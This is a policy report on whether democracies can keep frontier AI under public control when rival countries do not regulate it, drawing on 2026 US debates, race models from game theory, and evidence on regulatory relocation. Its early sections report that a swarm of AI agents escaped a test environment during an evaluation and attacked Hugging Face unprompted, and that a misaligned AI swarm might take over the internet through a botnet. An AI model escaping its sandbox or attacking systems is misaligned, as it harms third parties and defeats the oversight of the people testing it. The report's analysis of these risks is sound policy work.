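# Can democracies keep advanced AI under public control if rival countries do not regulate it?

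## What does public control of advanced AI mean, and why do rival countries matter to it?

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in even fewer countries build these systems, and people almost everywhere use them. This leads to a political dispute over whether the citizens of a democracy can set limits on the technology if other countries that build it do not adopt the same limits.

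The dispute intensified in Washington over three days in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that models were gaining capabilities faster than safety work could follow. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, although nobody had asked them to. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress raced into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

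Johnson's position was less absolute than that line suggests. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview "that's fine" if the companies wanted to slow down by themselves. He also told NBC that some guardrails were necessary, though he thought Congress was "less qualified" than the developers to know the details, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). He rejected a moratorium by law, which Amodei had not asked for. Amodei used "pacing" to mean letting training and technical progress continue while giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to check. Amodei also shared much of Johnson's worry. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports his insistence that no slowdown should let China overtake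 the United States and its allies.

The two men agreed about the rival but disagreed about who should set the pace. Amodei wanted governments to require every frontier company to do what his own had promised. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", a remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. These positions place control with the law, the companies and the president respectively, and only control by law is public control in the sense used here.

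### Who exercises public control

Public control is the ability of citizens, through elected bodies, courts and agencies, to set binding limits on a technology and have them obeyed. An unenforced statute does not meet this definition, and neither does a company's voluntary promise, even if the company keeps it.

Congress and state legislatures write the limits. Agencies apply them in daily decisions; the US Commerce Department, for instance, decides which advanced chips may go to which foreign buyers. Courts decide who pays for harm, and the prospect of paying can change a company's conduct before any regulator acts. Sacks made this point against the companies, which he thought faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Local governments control the planning permits that data centres need. Elections influence all of these bodies. *November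 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms, which gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. An election changes who makes the decisions, but it doesn't limit any AI system until the winners pass or enforce rules.

A company's control over its own AI is not public control, even when the company is strict with itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are outside experts with employee-level access who check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. In November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain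 in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) should become relative to people. Companies can adopt measures like these sooner than legislatures can pass a law, but each company interprets its own commitments, can drop them, and cannot impose them on competitors.

Control by an executive acting alone is harder to classify as public or not, because voters elect the president. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence" and, with the heads of six technology companies, a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The order places no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty, and the accord is voluntary (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles,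 *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By early December the White House and the companies had agreed on deadlines of the end of 2026 for an external auditor at each company and the end of January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

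That is real influence, perhaps more than the word "voluntary" implies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill that would require a licence before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The Straits Times called the government's pre-release review voluntary and reported doubts in the industry about its force. Under either account, no statute fixes the terms, so courts have little to enforce and a president can change the terms quickly. A president's bargain with six companies is therefore only partial public control, compared with an agency using powers granted by a legislature and subject to court review. That control may grow, since Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can come to shape what courts in negligence cases treat as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

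### Where a rule can bite

A government can intervene at each stage of developing and supplying a frontier model, from making the chips to serving customers. Each stage requires the government to have power over different things.

| Stage | What a rule can do | What must be within the government's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | License exports; refuse a site or a power connection | The chip maker, the exporter or the site |
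| Training | Cap computing power or the rate of improvement | The developer or its data centre |
| Use inside the developer's own firm | Require tests and human oversight before staff put a model to work | The developer |
| Release | Demand approval before sale or publication | The developer, or its wish to sell in the home market |
| Use by customers | Forbid certain purposes; assign liability | The customer |

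In the AI industry, compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. It is the most physical part of the business, so inspectors can count chips and customs officers can stop them. Export licences show the strength of this kind of control, but also that a government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the department issued a rule against that only in November.

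Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Rules on training are rare, but lawmakers have begun to draft them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House members of both parties, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into a frontier model. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

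Developers' internal use of their own models is easy to overlook. Staff can use a finished model for coding, research and building the next model long before a customer sees it. The process in which AI helps to build better AI is called recursive self-improvement. A rule that applies only from the point of sale would not cover this internal use. It also would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and no customer had started them. The SAFE draft would therefore put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

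Developers can release a model in two ways, with very different consequences for control. Most leading American companies keep the model on servers they run and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor users, block access from a particular country or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download them and, with enough computing power, run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A licensing law such as Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, can stop a domestic developer from publishing weights but cannot retrieve weights that a foreign developer has already put online.

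Customers come last, and they include a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants, a hospital, a police force and a teenager with a phone. A government can forbid certain uses, require that a person make the final decision, or make the user liable. The model's origin matters much less here, because a domestic bank is under the government's jurisdiction even if its model comes from abroad.

### How rivals enter

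A rival jurisdiction is a country or bloc that competes in AI and does not adopt the rule in question, so which countries count as rivals depends on the rule. China is the obvious rival if the United States limits training, but the United States is itself the rival if it refuses to copy a European rule.

The race argument holds that a country which regulates AI loses ground to rivals that do not, so its rules fail or backfire. Johnson gave a short version of it on CNN. One mechanism is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to the place with the weakest rules. Another is a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another because each fears losing business or power to the rest. Strict rules can also spread. In the Brussels Effect, firms or governments adopt European Union rules outside the EU, usually because a firm finds it cheaper to build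 one product to the strictest standard than to build several.

Four kinds of player matter most. The United States is home to the companies that signed the September accord. Its technical lead and its security are at stake, and so, in Trump's view as reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), is a stock market that depends on the industry. China, which the Los Angeles Times describes as the only major competitor, wants to catch up and still seeks American chips. It also has a domestic reason for caution, since its spy chief warned in September that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on the country. The European Union has few frontier developers but a large and rich market. Its AI Act sets duties for the makers of any "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can do many different tasks and be built into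 many products. The Union's stake is whether foreign makers will obey. Most other countries mainly import AI. They want access to it and protection from its harms, but have little say over how developers train it.

### Three claims that people run together

The argument in Washington mixed three claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another:

- Rivals undermine national rules.
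- Democracies cannot halt the technology.
- Democracies can still shape its deployment.

Halting means stopping the development of more capable systems, in one country or everywhere. Shaping deployment means deciding which systems may be sold or used, by whom, for what and on what conditions. An attempt to halt development everywhere fails if even one country with a capable developer refuses to stop. Shaping deployment at home requires compliance only from those who sell or use AI in that country, so a democracy can still do it even if it fails completely to halt development. Similarly, a health ministry cannot prevent a foreign laboratory from inventing a drug, but it can stop pharmacies in its own country from selling it.

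Some of the people closest to the technology hold both views. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but also outlined binding legislation, including audits and speed limits on self-improvement. Because his speed limits would apply during development, they would do more than shape deployment, but they would not halt development. Much of the current debate concerns this middle option, in which a country tries to slow its own developers without stopping them.

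"Cannot halt" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that a halt is impossible or that it would be unwise. Johnson said that AI companies can halt their work at any time. If so, the country that hosts them could presumably order them to, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Johnson objects to the consequences of stopping while China continues. That may be a decisive reason against a national halt, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. A worldwide halt is different because it requires the rival's consent.

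The claim about rivals can be read in two ways. If it means that every national rule fails when rivals don't regulate, it contradicts the claim about deployment, and one clear case of a rule that works would refute it. If it means that some rules are less effective or cost more, both claims can be true, and the useful question is which rules are affected, at which stage, and by how much.

Even firm control over deployment, though, protects people from the systems in use around them but not from everything a system abroad can do. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a misaligned AI swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A country that had banned such a system from its own market would suffer along with the rest.

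Rivals do not cause every failure of public control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. According to Hashim and colleagues, most provisions of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months. In Congress, responsibility for AI is split among committees that seldom act together. These delays would exist even if the United States had no competitor, so any test of the race argument must not count them as effects of competition with China.

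## Why might one country's AI rules fail when its rivals do not adopt them?

Officials tend to state the race argument briefly. The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, titled a May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race". The House of Representatives voted the same month for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China, but it did not become law.

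These statements combine four ways a rule in one country can fail because another country lacks it. Each depends on different facts, and a rule may be vulnerable to one but not the others.

### Four mechanisms

Firms and capital may relocate to countries with looser rules, a form of regulatory arbitrage, though whether AI companies actually do so is an empirical question. A developer might move its training runs, staff or legal seat abroad, and investors might build the next data centre there. The regulating country would then lose jobs, tax revenue and some of its legal hold over the developer. Relocation makes sense only if the rule depends on where the developer works, complying costs more than moving, and the destination has enough chips, electricity and engineers. A rule that covers everyone who sells to customers in the country gives a developer no reason to leave, because it would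 still apply from abroad. Even if no one moves, the threat of relocation can undermine regulation if legislators believe it.

Regulated firms may lose customers even if they stay in the country and comply. If their products cost more, arrive later or refuse more requests, buyers may switch to a foreign competitor. This happens only if buyers notice the difference, care more about price and capability than about whatever the rule protects, and can turn to a competitor that the rule does not cover. A government can prevent this in its home market by applying the same rule to imports, as governments do with cars and food. It cannot do so in third countries, where an American developer may compete with a Chinese one that does not have to follow the rule. The Trump administration cares a good deal about those markets. *America's AI Action Plan* calls on the United States to "drive adoption of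 American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world".

Harm from AI systems abroad may cross the border even if the domestic rule costs nothing and no company leaves. For example, criminals can use a foreign model to attack a hospital's computers, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can recall it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) predicts that cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation will probably come first, followed by help with biological weapons and eventually systems that nobody can control. For a country to be harmed this way, the foreign system must be capable of the damage, domestic defences must fail to stop it, and the harm must be able to cross borders. Many harms don't cross borders, such as a bank's unfair rejection of a loan applicant, which happens where the bank operates.

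Cross-border harm shows that a national rule is not enough, but it does not show that the country would be better off without one. A rule that stops careless laboratories at home removes one source of danger even if others remain abroad. A case against regulation would also have to show that the country needs the most advanced AI to defend itself and that the rule would delay getting it.

In the last mechanism, the unregulated rival moves ahead while regulation slows the other country, then uses its better AI to gain military or economic power through improved weapons, intelligence or productivity. OpenAI made this case to the US government in March 2025, when it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor who rejects the argument, says it holds only if the lead a country gains by deregulating lasts, regulation slows developers substantially,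 and the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. If a rival can copy an advance within months, for example, the country has given up lasting protection for a lead of only a few months.

A defender of the race argument can reply that even a brief lead might be decisive. If AI systems help build their successors, as Amodei said they had begun to do, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. Whether AI leads grow or fade is therefore one of the main questions the dispute depends on, and it affects this mechanism far more than the others.

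### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this kind of trap in game theory. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to regulate AI, and neither can bind the other. The table shows each outcome's value to country A, then to country B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | B regulates | B does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
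| **A regulates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not regulate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to regulate AI, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country. If B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating and 4 by not regulating. If B does not regulate, A gets 0 by regulating and 1 by not regulating. A therefore does better without rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. As a result, neither regulates and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had regulated. This could happen even if neither government is reckless or misinformed and voters in both countries want the rules.

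The result depends on two assumptions that usually go unexamined in the race argument. The first is that a country gains more from being the only one without rules (4) than from both countries having them (3). If both governments preferred mutual restraint, the game would be different and agreement more likely. The second is that regulating alone (0) is worse for a country than neither country having rules (1).

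The result of this second comparison depends on the rule. Suppose a country requires a doctor to confirm any diagnosis made with AI. Its patients benefit whether or not other countries adopt the rule, and its developers lose little. If regulating alone were worth 2 instead of 0, A would regulate even when B refused, because 2 is more than the 1 it would get if neither regulated. B would still have the higher payoff, but that would give A no reason to repeal its rule. The original numbers better fit a rule that slows the training of a country's most capable models. The table therefore can't show whether AI regulation in general is a prisoner's dilemma.

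### Rodrik's trilemma

The prisoner's dilemma explains why governments that are free to choose still choose badly. The economist Dani Rodrik offers a different explanation of how global markets limit democracies, which is that governments have fewer choices as markets merge. Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, argued that a society can have at most two of three things: full international economic integration, the nation-state and mass politics. He defined the nation-state as a territory with independent power to make and administer law, and mass politics as unrestricted voting rights, a high degree of political mobilisation, and institutions that respond to mobilised groups. In later versions, the three are deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics.

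Rodrik observed that borders hamper trade even where governments have removed tariffs. A contract between people in two countries is risky because local courts may be unwilling to enforce it and international courts unable to. National laws also cover what contracts leave out. In Rodrik's example, a consumer whose soda bottle explodes has no contract with the manufacturer that covers the accident and relies on the country's product liability law. Differences between national laws therefore divide the market, and a fully integrated market would need those differences to disappear or stop mattering.

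Rodrik saw two ways to reach full economic integration. In the first, governments keep their separate jurisdictions but shape their laws to suit international investors, with low taxes, deregulation and openness. Rodrik called this the "Golden Straitjacket", a name he borrowed from the journalist Thomas Friedman. Countries still hold elections, but voters can change little that matters to the economy. The second is global federalism, in which countries make laws together for the whole international market, roughly as American states do through their federal government. A country that rejects both has to accept less than full integration. Rodrik's model for this was the Bretton Woods system of the decades after 1945, when governments lowered many trade barriers but kept controls on capital and wide freedom in domestic policy.

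In a fully integrated AI market, a company could serve the same model from any data centre to any customer in the world. A democracy could fit its rules to what developers will tolerate, join a common regulator with real authority, or set its own rules and restrict products that break them. The United States already restricts the market for security reasons by requiring licences to export advanced chips, although people who make the race argument tend to present fitting rules to what developers will tolerate as the only realistic option.

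Rodrik expected global federalism to win over a hundred years, but thought the straitjacket or a protectionist backlash more likely within twenty. The backlash came, and Bibow (2026), in *Globalization—Quo Vadis?*, dates the unravelling of what Rodrik called "hyperglobalization" to 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Trump's first election. Bibow summarises Rodrik's later work as predicting that national politics in a democracy would always win a conflict with hyperglobalization in the end. That is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because it implies that voters who want protection badly enough will give up some of the market to get it.

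The main objection to the trilemma is that it treats matters of degree as an either-or choice. Palley (2021), in *National Policy Space*, argues that countries choose how far to integrate, in which areas and on what terms, so integration has no fixed effect on sovereignty or democracy. He separates formal sovereignty, the legal right to decide alone, from effective sovereignty, the ability to control what happens inside the country. A government that writes common rules with others gives up some formal sovereignty and may gain effective sovereignty. The trilemma also leaves out an arrangement Palley considers possible, in which nation-states negotiate deep integration with high social standards.

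Part of Palley's analysis supports the race argument, however. A country's policy options depend on what other countries do, so deeper integration elsewhere can reduce them even if the country itself changes nothing. He also thinks the threat of capital leaving can make regulation and corporate taxes less viable. He does not deny this loss of policy options, but he doubts that it is uniform or inevitable.

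*The Political-Economy Trilemma* uses indexes for 139 countries from 1975 to 2016 to test whether globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy trade off against one another. It finds that only globalisation and sovereignty did so in industrialised countries, while all three were linked in developing countries. These national averages cannot show whether a particular AI rule would survive, but they give little support to the idea that a rich country must choose between open markets and democracy.

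Joseph Stiglitz and Rodrik have since proposed a way to decide which policies need international rules. In Bibow's account, they would let countries do as they please unless a policy enriches one country at its neighbours' expense, and they would expect large, advanced countries to consider the damage their policies do to poorer ones. By that standard, a rule on how hospitals use AI would remain a national matter, but a government would find it harder to say the same of a decision to let its developers release a tool for crippling foreign power grids. Stiglitz and Rodrik were writing about economic policy, however, not AI safety.

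### A race to the precipice

Neither theory shows how much safety a competitor would sacrifice to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small model to answer that question, in which several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. The teams may be companies or, for present purposes, countries.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference.

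A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − D to overtake it. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − D is larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, because that is the most careful it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake. This means the leader takes more care when its lead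 is larger and less when enmity (e) is greater.

Armstrong and colleagues did not study a rule that binds only one team, but their formulas can be applied to that case. This author used them to calculate the figures in the table, which do not come from the paper. The calculations assume two countries, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. They also assume that the leader does exactly what its government requires and that the rival knows this.

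| Safety required of the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.4 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Rival | just under 0.3 | just over 70% | just under 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Rival | just under 0.4 | just over 60% | just under 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Rival | just under 0.7 | just over 30% | just under 0.35 |
| 1 | Rival | just under 0.8 | just over 20% | just under 0.40 |

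The mild rule of 0.5 is the worst, because it slows the leader just enough to make overtaking worthwhile, and the rival cuts its own precautions to do so. The country loses the race and the world becomes more dangerous, as the race argument predicts. The country also loses its lead under a rule of 0.9, but the rival can win without cutting its precautions as much, and the risk of disaster falls by nearly half compared with no rule. A binding rule raises the danger if it is set below 0.6 and lowers it if set above.

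The last column shows why a government might still refuse. Even the strictest rule leaves the leading country slightly worse off by its own measure, because it dislikes the rival's victory. In a closer race, the leader can be better off regulating and losing, because an unregulated race is so likely to end in disaster. With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.2, an unregulated leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2 and could expect a payoff of 0.2. A rule of 0.9 would let a rival with safety of almost 0.8 win, but would raise the regulating country's payoff to almost 0.4.

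Enmity has the opposite effect. A government with enmity e = 1 gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would reject any rule that cost it the lead, however much safer the outcome. Two people who accept the model could still disagree about a strict national rule if one of them thinks Chinese dominance would be about as bad as a catastrophe. Much of the argument in Washington seems to be about the value of e, though hardly anyone describes it in those terms.

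The result also depends on which country regulates, because a rule in the trailing country can make an unregulated leader more careful. If the follower adopts a binding safety minimum of 0.5 while the leader has no rule, the leader can raise its own safety to almost 0.7 without fear of being overtaken. The chance of disaster drops from 60% to just over 30%, and even the follower's payoff rises, from 0.20 to almost 0.35. These figures are also the author's arithmetic, and the effect occurs only if the leader believes the follower will obey its own rule.

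Armstrong and colleagues also calculated average risks for teams whose capabilities vary at random. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the risk rises with the number of teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, their formula gives a 73% chance of disaster with two teams and 87% with five. The risk for two teams falls to 60% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers call this effect of knowledge an information hazard, and it suggests that rules requiring developers to publish their progress could make disaster more likely.

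These percentages are not forecasts, and the model omits much that matters in the real dispute, including diffusion, the process by which rivals copy, steal or rediscover an advance. Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. When knowledge spreads that fast, a lead is a poor measure of who will finish first. The model also assumes a single winner, but several companies already sell advanced AI, and most harms can occur before anyone wins.

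In the model, each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by one unit. The model therefore leaves out rules that don't slow developers down and rules that prevent accidents that would have set them back. Abiri reports that some companies find well-designed governance speeds up their work. If that is true of a particular rule, the leader can obey it and keep its lead. The model also leaves out rules on who may use a finished system and for what, because it ends when someone builds the AI.

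### When does regulating the race help?

A later paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models a race of many rounds instead of a single sprint to study when a regulator should step in at all. It simulates 100 competing developers who tend to copy whoever does best. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers move at normal speed and give up some of their gains to take precautions. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. They also earn nothing for any round in which they are caught.

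When the prize is close, speed matters more than the benefits along the way. Suppose an unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that loses it the prize. If everyone cuts corners, they all reach the prize v times faster, but only a share 1 − p of them keep it. Universal safety is therefore better for the group when p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v).

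Between those two thresholds lies the trap. For developers who gain 50% in speed by cutting corners, Han and colleagues found three zones:

| Probability of a setback | Better for the group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Can do harm by holding back useful innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Cutting corners | Raises welfare |
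| Above 0.78 | Safety | Safety | Little, since developers are already careful |

At a risk of 0.6, in the middle zone, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Leaving aside the small benefits of each round, two safe developers get 5 each and two unsafe ones get 3 each. If an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one gets 6 and the safe one gets nothing. These figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's payoff formula. At a risk of 0.2 there is no dilemma, because both developers do better by taking the risk.

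Han and colleagues also included developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This tit-for-tat strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it does not change the thresholds in a short race, which weakens the case for relying on developers to police each other without a regulator. Adding competitors widens the middle zone of risk, where regulation is needed, until the zone above it disappears.

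In a long race, by contrast, the prize is far off, so developers depend on the benefits they earn in each round and mostly choose safety on their own. They can even be too cautious where risks are low, in which case lighter monitoring would raise welfare. Policymakers therefore need to know how risky the technology is and whether the race is near its end, but experts disagree on both.

The design of the penalty also matters. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later work by Han and co-authors in which punishing all unsafe behaviour reduced it in the middle zone but also suppressed useful innovation where risks were low. Punishing only developers who had broken a voluntary commitment still reduced unsafe behaviour substantially, without suppressing that innovation. A law that made the companies' September 2026 promises enforceable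 might therefore work better than one that imposed the same duties on everyone, provided the companies still chose to make legally enforceable promises.

The model measures welfare as the competitors' average payoff, so the "better for the group" column leaves out members of the public who would suffer from an accident but have no stake in the prize. Including them would make safety worth enforcing at lower levels of risk.

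It also assumes that every competitor faces the same chance of being caught. A national government can come close to ensuring this in a race among laboratories on its own territory, where a rule that slows all of them equally gives none an advantage. Neither Washington nor Beijing has such authority over the other's laboratories.

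## Do strict rules drive AI companies and investment abroad?

AI laws are too recent to provide much evidence. But governments have long set different rules for factories, workers and personal data, and economists have measured how companies responded. The record on pollution rules is especially long. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that if one country makes its factories pay to clean up, dirty production will gradually move to countries that do not. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies that tested this prediction against what companies did.

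A company would not pay more to escape a rule than it would cost to obey it. In 2005 American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their revenue to comply with environmental rules, and even paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1%.

Under the US Clean Air Act, factories face much stricter rules in counties whose air fails a federal standard, so researchers can compare plants in those counties with plants elsewhere. Other studies compare whole states or countries. The table gives some of the results that Dechezleprêtre and Sato collected.

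| What researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Counties in New York State, 1980–1990 | Strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants |
| US states, 1982 | Differences in rules had no systematic effect on where new plants opened |
| US states, 1977–1994 | A 10% rise in relative clean-up costs went with 0.79% less foreign investment in manufacturing, and 1.98% less in chemicals |
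| US multinationals, 1980s and 1990s | Companies in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9% |
| 42 countries, 1996–2011 | A 10% wider gap in energy prices raised imports between two countries by 0.2% |

Strict rules have the largest effect on where businesses locate when the alternative is nearby. A factory that moves to the next county keeps roughly the same customers, suppliers and workers, so a difference in rules can decide whether it moves. Between countries, transport costs, skilled labour and money already invested in buildings usually matter more. This suggests that strict AI rules are more likely to drive developers out of an American state than out of the country, at least when the rules depend on where the developer works.

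Regulation that has little effect on the whole economy may still seriously damage a single industry, such as frontier AI. Total employment in British Columbia rose 2% under its carbon tax, because the province returned the revenue to residents, but employment in basic chemicals fell by about 30%. In the United States, the average worker in a newly regulated sector lost earnings equal to 20% of their previous pay.

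AI companies can move engineers and software more easily than a data centre full of chips. Some of the pollution research found relocation hard to detect in industries with expensive plants, but found clearer evidence of it in industries that can move cheaply. A new AI rule is therefore more likely to affect where a company builds its next data centre than to make it abandon an existing one.

Electricity may matter more than AI law when AI companies choose where to invest. In *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location*, Saussay and Sato studied company acquisitions across 41 countries. They found that a 10% wider energy price gap between two countries raised cross-border acquisitions by 3.2%, with the strongest effect in energy-intensive industries. However, their simulations suggested that a carbon price in only one country would have a modest effect.

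### Can regulation pay for itself?

The economist Michael Porter and his co-author Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. A company under pressure to pollute less might find overlooked ways to save energy and materials. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that good rules cause innovation, and the strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of the rules.

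Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good evidence for the weak version. The European Union's carbon market, for instance, increased low-carbon innovation among the companies it covered by 30% compared with a control group. They did not find good evidence for the strong version. Innovation reduced the cost of regulation but did not eliminate it, and in some industries cleaner inventions replaced other inventions instead of adding to them.

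Productivity losses from pollution rules tended to fade. The largest plant-level study, with 1.2 million observations from American factories, found that productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in strictly regulated counties. Almost all of the drop came in the first year. Oil refineries around Los Angeles also lost productivity under tighter rules, but within a few years they were doing better than refineries elsewhere in the country.

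Researchers still disagree about how far these results generalise. Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* because they saw little consensus on whether innovation offsets the costs of regulation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also called the evidence inconclusive. A law requiring AI safety tests might well produce better tests, but developers could still spend more on the tests than they earn from them.

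### Governments may react even if companies stay

Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, studied 135 countries over 18 years and found that a country tended to cut its labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

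In *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013), William Olney found that weaker protection against dismissal for employees attracted more foreign investment, especially the kinds that can move most easily. He also found that governments weakened these protections to compete with one another.

These results are less comforting than the pollution studies. They also suggest that, in a race to the bottom on AI, a government that fears losing developers may keep its AI law but stop enforcing it. Anyone who only compared statutes would miss the change.

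### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It is a closer comparison with AI regulation because it covers digital companies that depend on data and applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These effects are large, but the study covered only the first few months under the law. The comparison could also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves a million dollars from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the EU loses one million but the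 gap between the two grows by two million.

The law also seems to have reduced the number of apps available. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and they found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Most apps are available in many countries, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Some of the missing apps may also have misused people's data, which the law was meant to stop.

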